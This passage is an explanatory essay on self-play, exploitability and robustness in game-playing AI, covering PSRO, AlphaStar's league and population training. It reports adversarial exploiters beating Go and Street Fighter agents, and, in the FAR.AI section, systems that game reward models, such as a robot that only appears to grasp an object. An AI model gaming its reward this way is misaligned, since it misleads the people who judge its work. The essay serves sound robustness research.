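# Self-play training and robustness: what exploitability measures and what it leaves out

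## Self-play, best responses and the definition of exploitability

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against current or past copies of itself. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) traces the method to Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s. TD-Gammon later reached master level at backgammon in the same way, and programs for chess, Go and poker followed. Self-play is attractive because the learner never runs short of opponents, and the opponents improve as fast as it does.

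A successful self-play run produces an agent that no opponent in its training can beat. It is natural to call such an agent robust, but less clear what it is robust to. The standard measure is exploitability, which is roughly the amount an agent stands to lose to the opponent best suited to beat it. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) reasonably interpret lower exploitability as "greater worst-case robustness against counter-play". Whether it is also evidence of robustness to changed rules, a badly written objective or a much stronger adversary depends on what goes into the measure.

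### Payoffs, best responses and the value of a game

An agent's strategy (reinforcement-learning papers say "policy") gives a probability for each available action in every situation the agent can observe. A strategy is pure if it always picks the same action in the same situation, and mixed if it randomises. In the simplest form of self-play, the agent plays many games against a frozen copy of itself, and a learning algorithm adjusts its strategy to score better against that copy. A frozen copy of the improved agent then becomes the opponent for the next round.

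Comparing scores requires a payoff function, the rule that assigns each player a score for each way a game can go. In chess, a player might score 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw; in poker, the score is the number of chips won or lost. A game is zero-sum if the players' scores always add up to zero, so in a two-player zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss.

A best response to a fixed strategy is the strategy that scores highest against it on average. It may do badly against other strategies. For example, the best response to a player who always plays rock is to always play paper, which loses every time to a player who always plays scissors.

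Suppose the first player had to announce a strategy, mixed or pure, before the second player chose a best response to it. The first player would pick the strategy whose worst case is least bad. Announcing first looks like a handicap, and with pure strategies it often is one. The minimax theorem, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes as the central result on zero-sum games, removes the handicap once players may randomise. Writing $u(x,y)$ for the first player's average payoff when the players use strategies $x$ and $y$,

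$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y) = v^*.$$

The value of the game, $v^*$, is the largest payoff the first player can guarantee, and also the most the second player can be forced to concede.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's equilibrium strategy guarantees that player the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Schmid and colleagues call this "perfect defence". Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable. If a game has two equilibria, the first player's strategy from one and the second player's strategy from the other also form an equilibrium, so we can call a single strategy an equilibrium strategy without specifying which equilibrium the opponent is playing.

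The value of a game need not be zero. In Kuhn poker, a toy game with a three-card deck and an ante of one chip, the player who acts first loses on average 1/18 of a chip (about 0.056) per hand when both sides play perfectly. *A Structural Threshold in Decision Capacity Governs Collapse in Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Kujur, 2026) uses this figure as a baseline. The first player loses this much without making any mistakes, so a sensible measure of mistakes has to allow for it.

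### Exploitability, and a worked example

Exploitability makes the allowance by subtraction. For a strategy $x$ of the first player it is the value of the game minus the payoff against a best response:

$$\text{exploitability}(x) = v^* - \min_y u(x,y).$$

It is zero for an equilibrium strategy and positive for every other. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) has the definition in this one-player form. Often, though, researchers want to score a pair of strategies, one for each seat, and then they add the two players' shortfalls. The sum goes by the name NashConv, and in it the value of the game cancels:

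$$\text{NashConv}(x,y) = \max_{x'} u(x',y) - \min_{y'} u(x,y').$$

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) notes that exploitability is convenient because one can compute it for a pair of strategies without first solving the game. This still requires a best response to each strategy, and finding those exactly takes a full pass through the game tree, which is infeasible in Go.

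Papers define exploitability differently. Schmid and colleagues divide the sum by two, as does *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on reproducing earlier results. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, reports the undivided sum. The same pair of strategies may therefore score 1 in one paper and 2 in another.

We can calculate exploitability by hand in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and an agent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent has three pure strategies to try.

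| Opponent always plays | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Opponent's average gain per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.2 (against scissors) | 0.3 (against paper) | −0.1 |
| Paper | 0.5 (against rock) | 0.2 (against scissors) | +0.3 |
| Scissors | 0.3 (against paper) | 0.5 (against rock) | −0.2 |

Randomising cannot help the opponent, because a mixture earns a weighted average of the figures in the last column, and no average exceeds its largest term. The best response is therefore to play paper every time. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0 and the agent's exploitability is 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3. If the same agent sits in both seats, NashConv is 0.6 and the average per player is again 0.3. An agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. An agent that plays each throw a third of the time wins, loses and ties equally often against any opponent, so its exploitability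 is 0.

The even mix also wins nothing on average. Against an opponent who always plays rock, it breaks even, while paper would win every round. Exploitability measures defence, not playing strength, which is how well an agent scores against ordinary opponents. Timbers and colleagues trained an agent with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm on Leduc poker, a game with a six-card deck. A near-equilibrium opponent won 0.72 a game from it, while a best response would have won about 2.4. Two agents can also be equally exploitable but very different in strength. Timbers and colleagues give the example of a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play and a program that always resigns, which are both maximally exploitable.

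### Why naive self-play can go round in circles

Rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, so the three throws can't be ranked. This property, called non-transitivity, can make the simplest kind of self-play fail. Suppose the first agent always plays rock. Training against it produces an agent that always plays paper, training against that one produces scissors, and training against scissors produces rock again. Every generation beats its predecessor in every round, so the training record looks like steady progress, but exploitability stays at 1.

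Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play can fail because it assumes that an agent which beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This assumption holds in a transitive game, where each agent $v$ has a rating $f(v)$ and the payoff between two agents is the difference, $f(v) - f(w)$. Few games are purely transitive or purely cyclic, but Balduzzi et al. prove that every symmetric zero-sum game between trained agents splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, in which an agent's wins against some opponents exactly offset its losses to others.

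The cyclic part also appears outside toy games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the paper on AlphaStar, describes StarCraft as having "a vast space of cyclic, non-transitive strategies". Google DeepMind (2019), which built AlphaStar, described self-play agents that forget how to beat their earlier selves and end up "chasing their tail".

Playing the three generations of the rock-paper-scissors agent equally often produces the even mix, which nobody can exploit. Similarly, under learning rules that shift the strategy a little at each step, the average strategy over training approaches equilibrium while the latest strategy keeps circling. But practitioners who train neural networks normally keep the last network, since averaging the weights of many networks does not average their strategies. Savcı found that after 5,000 steps of plain gradient self-play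 on rock-paper-scissors, the last strategy had a NashConv of 1.999 out of a possible 2. Three methods that also pull the strategy towards a reference strategy, which damps the circling, all ended below 0.002.

How much this matters varies from game to game. Savcı also trained agents on board games, froze them, and then trained an exploiter for each, an opponent trained only to beat that agent. In Connect Four, the exploiter won 79% of games against the naive self-play agent and 43 to 44% against the best of the damped agents. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess on a three-by-four board, the exploiter won only 25% against the naive agent, less than against any other. The naive agent also beat two of the damped agents head to head, and its vulnerability had fallen steadily during training, with no sign of a cycle. So naive self-play sometimes produces an agent that is hard to exploit,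 but beating its own past versions doesn't show that an agent is. This is one reason for population training, in which an agent plays against a range of other trained opponents.

### What the definition varies and what it holds fixed

Papers in this field usually begin by defining the game as a list of components. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) gives a typical list: players, states, actions, observations, a rule for transitions between states, rewards, a discount on later rewards, and a distribution over starting states. Computing exploitability means holding all of these fixed and searching only over the opponent's strategy.

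That search is very wide. It covers every strategy that the rules allow, including those that no human would think of and those that would lose to any beginner. It even allows the opponent to know the agent's strategy perfectly, down to the probabilities, though not the agent's hidden cards. A proof of zero exploitability is therefore a stronger statement about opponents than any amount of testing could support. Everything else stays where it was:

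- the rules, including who plays and which actions each player has
- the dynamics, meaning what each action does, the odds of each chance event and the positions from which play starts
- the observations, or what each player gets to see
- the payoff function
- the agent itself, with the strategy it had on the day of the assessment

Changing one of these items does more than add noise to the measurement. Kujur took Kuhn poker and removed the first player's option to bet, so that this player could only check and then fold to any bet. The opponent's best response is to bet every time and collect the ante, so the first player loses a full chip per hand. Yet this player has only one strategy left, and the only strategy in a game is trivially an equilibrium strategy. Its exploitability is zero, just as it was for a perfect player before the change. The loss has gone from 0.056 to 1 and the measure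 has not moved, because the value of the game fell along with the payoff. (In Kujur's main experiment the loss was 0.926, since the opponent still made a random choice 15% of the time.)

### More players, or shared interests

The guarantee behind exploitability holds in two-player zero-sum games because the opponent gains whatever the agent loses, so an opponent with nothing to gain can't harm the agent. With a third player or partly shared interests, an opponent may be able to harm the agent without gaining anything itself.

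*Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) gives the example of a two-player coordination game. Each player picks *a* or *b*, and both score 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. One self-play run can settle on *a* and another on *b*, and each resulting agent is in equilibrium with a copy of itself. If an agent from the first run plays an agent from the second, both score 0. Because the equilibria are not interchangeable, a player's strategy can only be called an equilibrium strategy in relation to the other player's strategy.

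The guarantee does not hold for games with more than two players, even if the scores add up to zero. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) points out that any two-player game, however cooperative, can be made zero-sum by adding a dummy third player who makes no choices and receives minus the sum of the other two scores. Adding this player removes none of the original game's difficulties.

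Coalitions also matter, as in a three-player game that MacQueen and Wright call Offense-Defense. Player 0 either relaxes or defends, while players 1 and 2 each choose whether to attack player 0 or one another. A player who attacks player 0 while it is relaxing wins an amount β from it. But anyone who attacks player 0 loses β if the remaining player attacks them at the same time. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel.

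Suppose that player 0 relaxes while the other two players fight each other. Everyone scores 0, and this is an exact equilibrium. If one of the fighters attacked player 0 instead, it would win β from player 0 and lose β to the other fighter. If both attack player 0 at once, each gains β and player 0 loses 2β. NashConv is still zero at the equilibrium because no player can gain by deviating alone.

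Researchers also report exploitability for games with many players, but there it measures something different. *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) defines it for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of shifting alliances, as the average gain one player can make by deviating while the other six keep to the agent's strategy. This measures how an outsider fares among six copies of the agent and leaves out how one copy fares among six outsiders, which is usually what an operator wants to know. In a two-player zero-sum game, measuring one also gives the other.

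In Diplomacy, two expert players who tried to find the agent's weaknesses scored 5.7% against six copies of it, where an equal share is 14.3%. A single copy of the agent scored 26.6% in 116 anonymous games on a public website. The second result is good evidence that the agent plays well among ordinary opponents, but it does not test how the agent would do against six players working together to beat it.

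Self-play can still be useful outside the two-player case. MacQueen and Wright prove that an agent trained by a broad class of self-play methods can lose only a bounded amount to new opponents if the game meets two conditions. The game must be close to a sum of separate two-player constant-sum games, and an equilibrium of the whole game must be nearly an equilibrium in each of those pairwise games. Offense-Defense satisfies only the first condition. Their experiments on Leduc poker suggest that self-play settles in a region of the game where both conditions roughly hold, which may help to explain why self-play programs have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker without a theoretical guarantee.

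### Three kinds of robustness

In a two-player zero-sum game, zero exploitability fully addresses one of the concerns people have when they deploy trained agents. They have at least two others, and each concern involves different items on the list of things held fixed.

Distribution shift is a difference between training and use in the opponents, rules or environment an agent meets. Exploitability accounts for unfamiliar opponents because it is measured against the opponent that does best against the agent. It doesn't account for a new rule, an altered starting position or a sensor that stops working. An agent with low exploitability might still cope with such changes, perhaps because training against strong opponents taught it something general, but that has to be tested because it doesn't follow from the definition.

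Goal misspecification means that the payoff function rewards something other than what the designer wanted. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the designer might want a win with rock to count double, while the training code counts it once. Successful training then yields the even mix, which has exploitability 0 in the game as coded. In the intended game, an opponent who always plays rock against this mix wins 2 points a third of the time and loses 1 point a third of the time, for an average gain of one third of a point per round. The optimal strategy in that game is a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors, but more training on the coded game would only bring the agent closer to the even mix. This is a mild case, because the designer at least wanted the agent to win. Often the payoff completely omits something that matters, such as how the agent wins.

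A capability gain is an increase in the skill, computing power or available actions of the agent or its opponents after the assessment. If an agent's exploitability is zero, a more skilful opponent changes nothing, because the best response was already the most skilful opponent possible. An opponent with new actions or new information can still beat the agent. For example, a player who could see the agent's hand forming before choosing a throw would beat an even mix of rock, paper and scissors every time. In large games, researchers can report only estimated exploitability, which is the loss inflicted by the best opponent they found, and a stronger opponent may inflict a larger loss. Gains on the agent's side require a new assessment, because an agent with more training or more computation per move plays a different strategy, which the old figure doesn't describe.

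## The case that lower exploitability makes agents robust

The case for treating low exploitability as robustness follows from the definition. For any strategy $x$ with exploitability $e$,

$$u(x,y) \ge v^* - e \quad \text{for every opponent strategy } y.$$

The argument depends on the guarantee covering every opponent, so nobody has to list the opponents in advance. The same floor on the agent's expected payoff holds against a novice who moves at random, a world champion, and a program that has not been built yet.

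The floor on a player's average payoff per game also holds over a long match. The rock-paper-scissors player with an exploitability of 0.3 loses at most 30 points on average over 100 rounds, even to an opponent who spends the first 50 studying it. The floor also holds if the mix of opponents changes, because the average payoff can't be below the floor if the payoff against each opponent isn't.

Low exploitability is most valuable when opponents can choose whom to attack. An agent that wins comfortably against today's players may lose badly next month if one of them finds a weakness and tells the others. Measuring the agent's exploitability reveals this risk, which its tournament record does not show.

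The argument can also apply to more than conventional opponents, because the guarantee covers anything a designer can model as an opponent's move. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) describes earlier work by Vinitsky and colleagues, who trained a controller against a population of adversaries that disturbed the physics of its environment. The controller coped better with unfamiliar test conditions and was less brittle than one trained on randomly varied conditions. Researchers have applied similar reasoning to language models, with an attacking model as the opponent. In each case, the guarantee covers only the disturbances that the designer allowed the adversary to make.

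This guarantee is useful only if $e$ is small. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, a player with an exploitability of 1 is guaranteed only a score of at least −1, which is a loss. The practical case therefore depends on training methods that can reduce exploitability in games of realistic size.

### Policy-space response oracles

Naive self-play goes round in circles at rock-paper-scissors because it trains only against the latest opponent. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed keeping all the earlier ones. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), treats each trained policy as if it were a single move in a larger game:

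1. Play the policies collected so far against each other and record the average scores in a payoff table.
2. Solve the table, which means finding a mixture of policies that would be an equilibrium if both players had to choose from the collection.
3. Freeze that mixture and train a new policy to beat opponents drawn from it. (The "oracle" is whatever procedure supplies this best response.)
4. Add the new policy to the collection, fill in the missing scores and go back to step 2.

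If the best response in step 3 gains nothing, the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game and the procedure can stop. The following example applies the procedure to rock-paper-scissors, with both players starting with only rock.

| Round | Policies in the table | Solution of the table | Best response to it | Exploitability of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
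| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | Nothing gains | 0 |

Naive self-play would have gone back to rock in round 3, but PSRO still has the other two policies and finds the even mix. Exploitability stays at 1 for two rounds and then drops straight to 0, so a flat curve early in training doesn't mean the method has failed.

Step 2 allows different ways of weighting the policies, and several older algorithms are special cases. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives naive self-play, weighting all past policies equally gives fictitious play, and using equilibrium weights gives double oracle. A policy trained with pure equilibrium weights gets no practice against opponents that the equilibrium leaves out, so Lanctot and colleagues gave every policy in the collection a minimum chance of being the opponent.

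Their first experiment measured how much agents depend on the opponents they trained with. In Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a light beam. On one small map, pairs of agents that had learned together scored a combined 30.4 points per game, while pairs from separate runs of the same algorithm scored 20.0, or 34% less. On another map the drop was 72%. A parallel version of PSRO reduced these drops to 5.5% and 15%. The results show that independently trained agents had fitted their play to one particular opponent, and that training against a mixture of opponents largely fixed this. They don't show which agent would win, because the score is a combined total.

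The second experiment, on the toy game Leduc poker, was less favourable. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first than that of neural fictitious self-play, a method that trains against the opponent's average past behaviour. But it then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest this is because PSRO chooses among whole policies before the hand begins, while neural fictitious self-play learns how to randomise at each decision, which matters a lot in poker. PSRO did score better against a fixed set of weaker programs, even though its worst-case guarantee was weaker.

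PSRO also takes a lot of computation, because each round requires a full training run and then more games to fill in the table. In rock-paper-scissors, it had to discover every strategy before it could stop, although Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that equilibria of many longer games use relatively few strategies. *Reinforcement Learning* makes the related criticism that treating a game with many steps as one table of complete strategies makes the number of strategies grow exponentially with the length of the game.

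Researchers were still working on these problems in 2026. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes the simulated games from the procedure, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to train agents on less play. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) replaces the neural networks with human-readable programs written by a large language model.

### AlphaStar's league

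The best-known large system of this type is the league that trained AlphaStar to play StarCraft II. Like PSRO, it keeps frozen copies of earlier agents (called players) and trains new agents against mixtures of them. It differs from PSRO by giving its agents three separate jobs, which *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes in detail.

The main agents, which the developers intended to deploy, spent 35% of their training games on self-play and 50% on past players from the whole league. The remaining 15% went to past main agents that they could no longer beat and to past exploiters. Among past players, the league favoured the difficult ones. If an agent beats a player with probability $p$, that player's weight is $(1-p)^k$ for some positive $k$. With $k = 2$ and three players that the agent beats 95%, 60% and 20% of the time, the hardest gets about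 80% of the games and the easiest 0.3%. Under equal weights, an agent could ignore a rare strategy that beats it with little effect on its average result.

Main exploiters train only to beat the main agents. They need not be good players overall, and one may rely on a single trick. Once a main exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or reaches its time limit, the league stores a copy and resets the exploiter to its starting point so that it can learn a different strategy. The main agents then have to learn to handle the stored copy.

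League exploiters train against every past player to find strategies that no player in the league can beat. They add strategies that the main agents and their exploiters have both missed.

The full league had three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, and it produced almost 900 players in 44 days. To find out what each part contributed, the developers ran smaller versions on one map with one match-up. Main agents trained without exploiters reached an Elo rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the version without exploiters. The developers also measured exploitability by comparing whole leagues, with each side picking its best mixture of players. The three versions scored 6%, 35% and 62%, where a higher score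 means a league is less exploitable.

A second set of runs, without exploiters, varied how the main agent's opponents were chosen.

| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Latest copy only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest copy, half hardest past players | 1,540 | 71% |

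Naive self-play produces an agent rated within 21 points of the top, but that agent loses more than half its games to some earlier version of itself, a weakness that the rating alone doesn't show. The combined method fixes this without losing strength, which is good evidence that making agents more robust to opponents need not reduce their performance.

There is less evidence on how exploitable the finished AlphaStar was. As training went on, the main exploiters did worse against the main agents, and the main agents did better against a held-out set of agents that followed specific human strategies. Both results suggest that the main agents became more robust. But in the test where AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players, it used anonymous accounts so that opponents could not prepare. The developers say this test does not directly measure how well AlphaStar would do against people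 who could play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses.

The league also relied heavily on human games. Every agent began by imitating human players, and in the smaller runs an agent trained without any human data reached a rating of only 149. Exploiters went back to the imitation agent whenever the league reset them, so their search for weaknesses kept starting from human styles of play. This probably helped against human opponents, but it may have left the main agents less prepared for strategies that no human would try, which the minimax guarantee is also supposed to cover. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* describes a later system that gives each exploiter a specific goal, and reports that this makes exploiters much better at finding weaknesses.

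### Regularised self-play

A league has to store and train many agents. Regularised self-play is meant to reach equilibrium with just one, by changing the payoffs so that its strategy stops cycling during training. DeepMind used this kind of method for DeepNash, its program for Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces.

The method starts with a reference strategy $r$ and charges each player for moving away from it. The first player's payoff becomes

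$$u(x,y) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(x\,\|\,r) + \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,r), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(x\,\|\,r) = \sum_i x_i \log\frac{x_i}{r_i}.$$

The KL term is zero when a strategy matches the reference and grows as they diverge, and $\eta$ sets the size of the penalty. The altered game is still zero-sum, but it has only one equilibrium, and learning rules that would cycle in the original game can converge to it. The penalty pulls this equilibrium towards $r$, so it is not quite an equilibrium of the original game. The method therefore makes it the new reference and solves the game again, and each round removes some of the remaining error.

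In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the first reference can be the earlier mix of 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, with $\eta = 0.25$. The altered game's equilibrium is about 33% rock, 39.5% paper and 27.5% scissors, which cuts exploitability from 0.3 to 0.065. Using this mix as the next reference lowers exploitability to 0.047, and a third round lowers it to 0.013. We keep the last strategy, as with the damped methods in Savcı's experiments.

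AlphaStar's training also penalised departures from a reference strategy, in this case a fixed one learned by imitating human play. The penalty was used to keep the agents exploring sensible strategies, and it didn't bring them closer to equilibrium step by step.

### How much harder population training makes an attack

Few studies have directly tested whether training against more opponents protects an agent from a new exploiter. Czempin and Gleave did so in 2022, using deliberately simple methods. Earlier work by Gleave and colleagues had shown that an exploiter could beat self-play agents in simulated robot contests with only 3% as much training as its victims. Training the victim further against that exploiter protected it from that exploiter, but a new one trained the same way could still beat it. Czempin and Gleave suspected that the victims had seen too few kinds of opponent.

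They trained each protected agent against $n$ opponents that differed only in the random initialization of their networks. Training alternated between the agent and its opponents, and every opponent received as many training steps as the agent, so the method took $n+1$ times as much computation as ordinary self-play. For each setting, they trained five victims and attacked each with three new exploiters, for a total of 15 attacks per setting. An exploiter could play unlimited games against its frozen victim but could not inspect the victim's network. They measured robustness by the number of training steps the exploiter needed to outperform the victim.

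The first game was a zero-sum version of Laser Tag, in which the player who is hit loses a point. Victims trained for 25 million steps. Exploiters overtook the self-play victims after fewer than 15 million steps on average, though some victims were much harder to beat than others. Czempin and Gleave then tried populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Successful attacks tended to take more steps as the population grew, and at 80 they took almost twice as many as against self-play, though later additions helped less than earlier ones.

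This gain is real, but it requires far more training. With 80 opponents, the defender uses 81 times as much training, about two billion steps in total, to make the attacker's job less than twice as long. Czempin and Gleave argue that this is often acceptable, because a company can limit how many games an outsider plays against its agent and usually has far more computing power than most attackers. Once an agent has stopped improving, extra self-play is also of little use, so the spare computing power is better used to train against more opponents.

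The result also depends on how long the exploiters train. Exploiters that kept training up to 50 million steps did eventually beat the population-trained victims on average. Against the self-play victims, the exploiters' average performance got worse after about 20 million steps, so self-play looks more robust when training runs longer. Czempin and Gleave think the exploiters' training may have been less stable against self-play victims, which would mean the attack failed for reasons other than the victims' robustness. The step counts show how long a successful attack takes, but these experiments do not establish a minimax guarantee, which would limit how much an agent can lose however long the attacker trains.

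In the second game, Simple Push, an aggressor and a defender move on a plane with two landmarks, one of which is the target. The defender tries to get near the target, and the aggressor tries to keep it away. Only the defender knows which landmark is the target. The aggressor has to work this out by watching the defender, so the defender can try to mislead it.

At first Czempin and Gleave could not find a successful exploiter in this game. They then added a channel that let each player send its opponent one of 50 meaningless symbols per step. The symbols had no effect on the score and the best policy is to ignore them, but exploiters could now beat self-play agents. Exploiters playing the defender scored almost twice as much as the ordinary self-play defender. The attack failed with fewer than 25 symbols.

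Population training worked better in Simple Push. Czempin and Gleave trained the aggressor against populations of 2, 4, 8 or 16 opponents. After 25 million steps, new exploiters scored no more against these agents than ordinary opponents did, and even after 50 million steps their advantage was small. But 16 opponents gave no more protection than two did. Czempin and Gleave attribute this to Simple Push having only a handful of broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows many variations. If they are right, the population needed depends on how many distinct strategies a game contains and not on the size of its state space, so small populations might be enough in some complicated environments. Results from two small games are too little evidence to establish this.

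### Larger populations and stronger attacks

Returns are poor partly because every opponent has to learn the basics from scratch. *NeuPL* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by storing the whole population in one neural network. The network takes a description of the opponent mixture as an extra input and plays the policy trained against that mixture. The policies share skills such as moving around the map, so a new policy needs to learn only what is different about its opponents.

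"NeuPL: Neural Population Learning" tested its method on running-with-scissors, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which players walk around a grid collecting items and see only a small area in front of them. Larger populations were less exploitable by other populations, but going beyond eight policies made little difference. When the population could be larger, the number of distinct policies levelled off at about 12. A NeuPL population of eight could also exploit populations of eight produced by PSRO, even when PSRO had used twice as many training updates.

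Another of their experiments matters more for judging claims of robustness. They froze several mixtures of strong policies and trained exploiters against them. Exploiters that started from a random network learned to beat a mixture of the two simplest policies, but failed against mixtures of four and seven despite long training. Exploiters that started with parts of the trained NeuPL network beat all three. An agent can therefore look unexploitable because the attacker hasn't learned to play the game well enough.

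Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* that exploitability rates one chosen mixture, not the population it came from. Suppose one player's population contains rock, paper and scissors and the opponent's contains only rock. In the solution to their payoff table, the first player always plays paper, which scissors fully exploits, even though the same population could have produced the even mix. Liu and colleagues propose scoring a population by the best guaranteed payoff that any mixture of its members could achieve.

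On a payoff table of 888 AlphaStar policies, a version of PSRO that rewards new policies for being different did best on both this measure and exploitability. But the guarantee applies only to the mixture that someone deploys, so having a safe mixture in the population doesn't protect someone who deploys an unsafe one.

Recent results from a harder game, the fighting game Street Fighter II, are discouraging. *Reinforcement Learning* includes a comparison of agents that see the screen as a human player would. After training agents by PSRO, league training and several other methods, the experimenters froze the highest-rated agents and trained an exploiter against each. The exploiters won 94% of games against the league's agents and between 88% and 97% against those from PSRO, depending on which side of the screen the agent played. An agent trained only against the game's built-in opponent lost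 99%. League training had produced the highest-rated agent in the comparison, so it clearly made agents stronger.

Population training therefore helped a little, but not enough to make the guarantee useful. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, losing 94% of games means an average payoff of −0.88, and the true worst case may be lower. Human players could also beat the agents fairly consistently, without a trained exploiter, by staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment.

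## The case that it only makes stronger competitors, and the case for varied training

The Street Fighter II agents were strong but easy to exploit. Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, expect this pattern to be common and argue that an agent's average performance tends to improve faster than its worst-case performance. Other researchers accept much of this but think robustness comes mainly from training in varied environments with varied partners. They treat exploitability as one of several measurements.

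### The FAR.AI argument

FAR.AI wrote in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that it knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial problem that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Image classifiers show how far accuracy under attack can fall below ordinary accuracy. At the time, the best classifier got 91.0% of unaltered photographs right on the ImageNet test. A leading defended classifier could guarantee only 77.8% if an attacker changed the pixels very slightly. For somewhat larger changes that people still can't see, it could guarantee 54.6%, which is less than the 62% a 2012 classifier got on unaltered photographs.

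Superhuman Go programs are the main evidence against the view that these systems fail because they aren't yet good enough. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that exploiters that lose to amateurs can beat these programs. Go ought to be a favourable case, since a Go program trains only to beat its opponent. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) concludes that robustness will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended applications.

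Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes to the weakness. An agent that only meets opponents that match its strength and way of reasoning has little reason to explore, and may settle into habits that neither copy can exploit. Czempin and Gleave describe this as a local equilibrium, where no small change of strategy helps either player but a very different strategy might. Training against one exploiter may just move the agent to another local equilibrium, which would explain why a new exploiter can still beat it. Self-play is a plausible cause, but Tseng and colleagues inferred its role by elimination, after showing that a different type of neural network had the same weakness. They did not train a Go program by another method, and they acknowledge that deep learning in general may be the cause.

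FAR.AI worries most about AI systems that help to train other AI systems. For example, a reward model scores the behaviour of a system in training, in place of a human judge. The system can raise its score by doing the job better or by finding behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores highly. In one case, training produced a system that appeared to grasp an object without grasping it. The payoff function counted this as a success, so a measure based on that function would have done the same.

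### Which of these claims are logical

Exploitability depends only on the strategy, the rules and the payoff function. If two designers want different things but write the same game code, the same agent gets the same score for both, so the score can't show which designer got what they wanted. It follows logically that no score computed inside a game can show whether it is the right game, and no experiment or improvement in training could change that.

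A single example is also enough to prove that a strong agent can be highly exploitable, such as a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play. How often training produces such agents, whether self-play is the cause, and whether the gap between strength and robustness will persist as systems improve are empirical questions.

FAR.AI is fairly cautious about these empirical claims. It concedes that more capable systems are often more robust, that an unexploitable tic-tac-toe player is possible, and that researchers may well bound exploitability in poker. It gave a 35% chance that AI systems will always be open to attacks with catastrophic results. As a test, it proposed measuring how quickly average skill and robustness each improve as systems grow. The gap between them will widen if robustness improves more slowly and eventually close if it improves faster.

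The empirical claims are that trained agents are more exploitable than their ratings suggest. These claims depend on exploitability as a measure, so they are not objections to it. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO and the method behind DeepNash as possible remedies, so on this point their view is close to that of the advocates of population training. Only the claim about payoff functions concerns something that exploitability cannot capture, however well we estimate it.

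The size of the worst case also matters. FAR.AI gives the example of a self-driving car that scores 1 for reaching its destination and −10 for crashing. A flaw in its reward model also gives it 3 for circling the block when it sees certain stickers on road signs. An attacker with stickers can waste the passengers' time but can't make the car crash. Many applications may need only this weaker kind of robustness, which rules out the worst failures but not all of them and is easier to achieve.

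### Choosing environments by regret

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) aims for agents that can cope with unfamiliar environments and inputs as well as unfamiliar players. The usual approach is to train on many versions of an environment, such as mazes with different walls. The simplest method picks versions at random, while a more ambitious one uses a "teacher", a procedure that looks for useful versions.

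The teacher needs something to maximise. One option, which *COvolve* (2026) describes, is to choose whatever version gives the agent its lowest score. But a maze with no exit does this perfectly and teaches the agent nothing. Regret avoids the problem by comparing the agent with the best possible performance in the same version:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta) - U(\pi,\theta).$$

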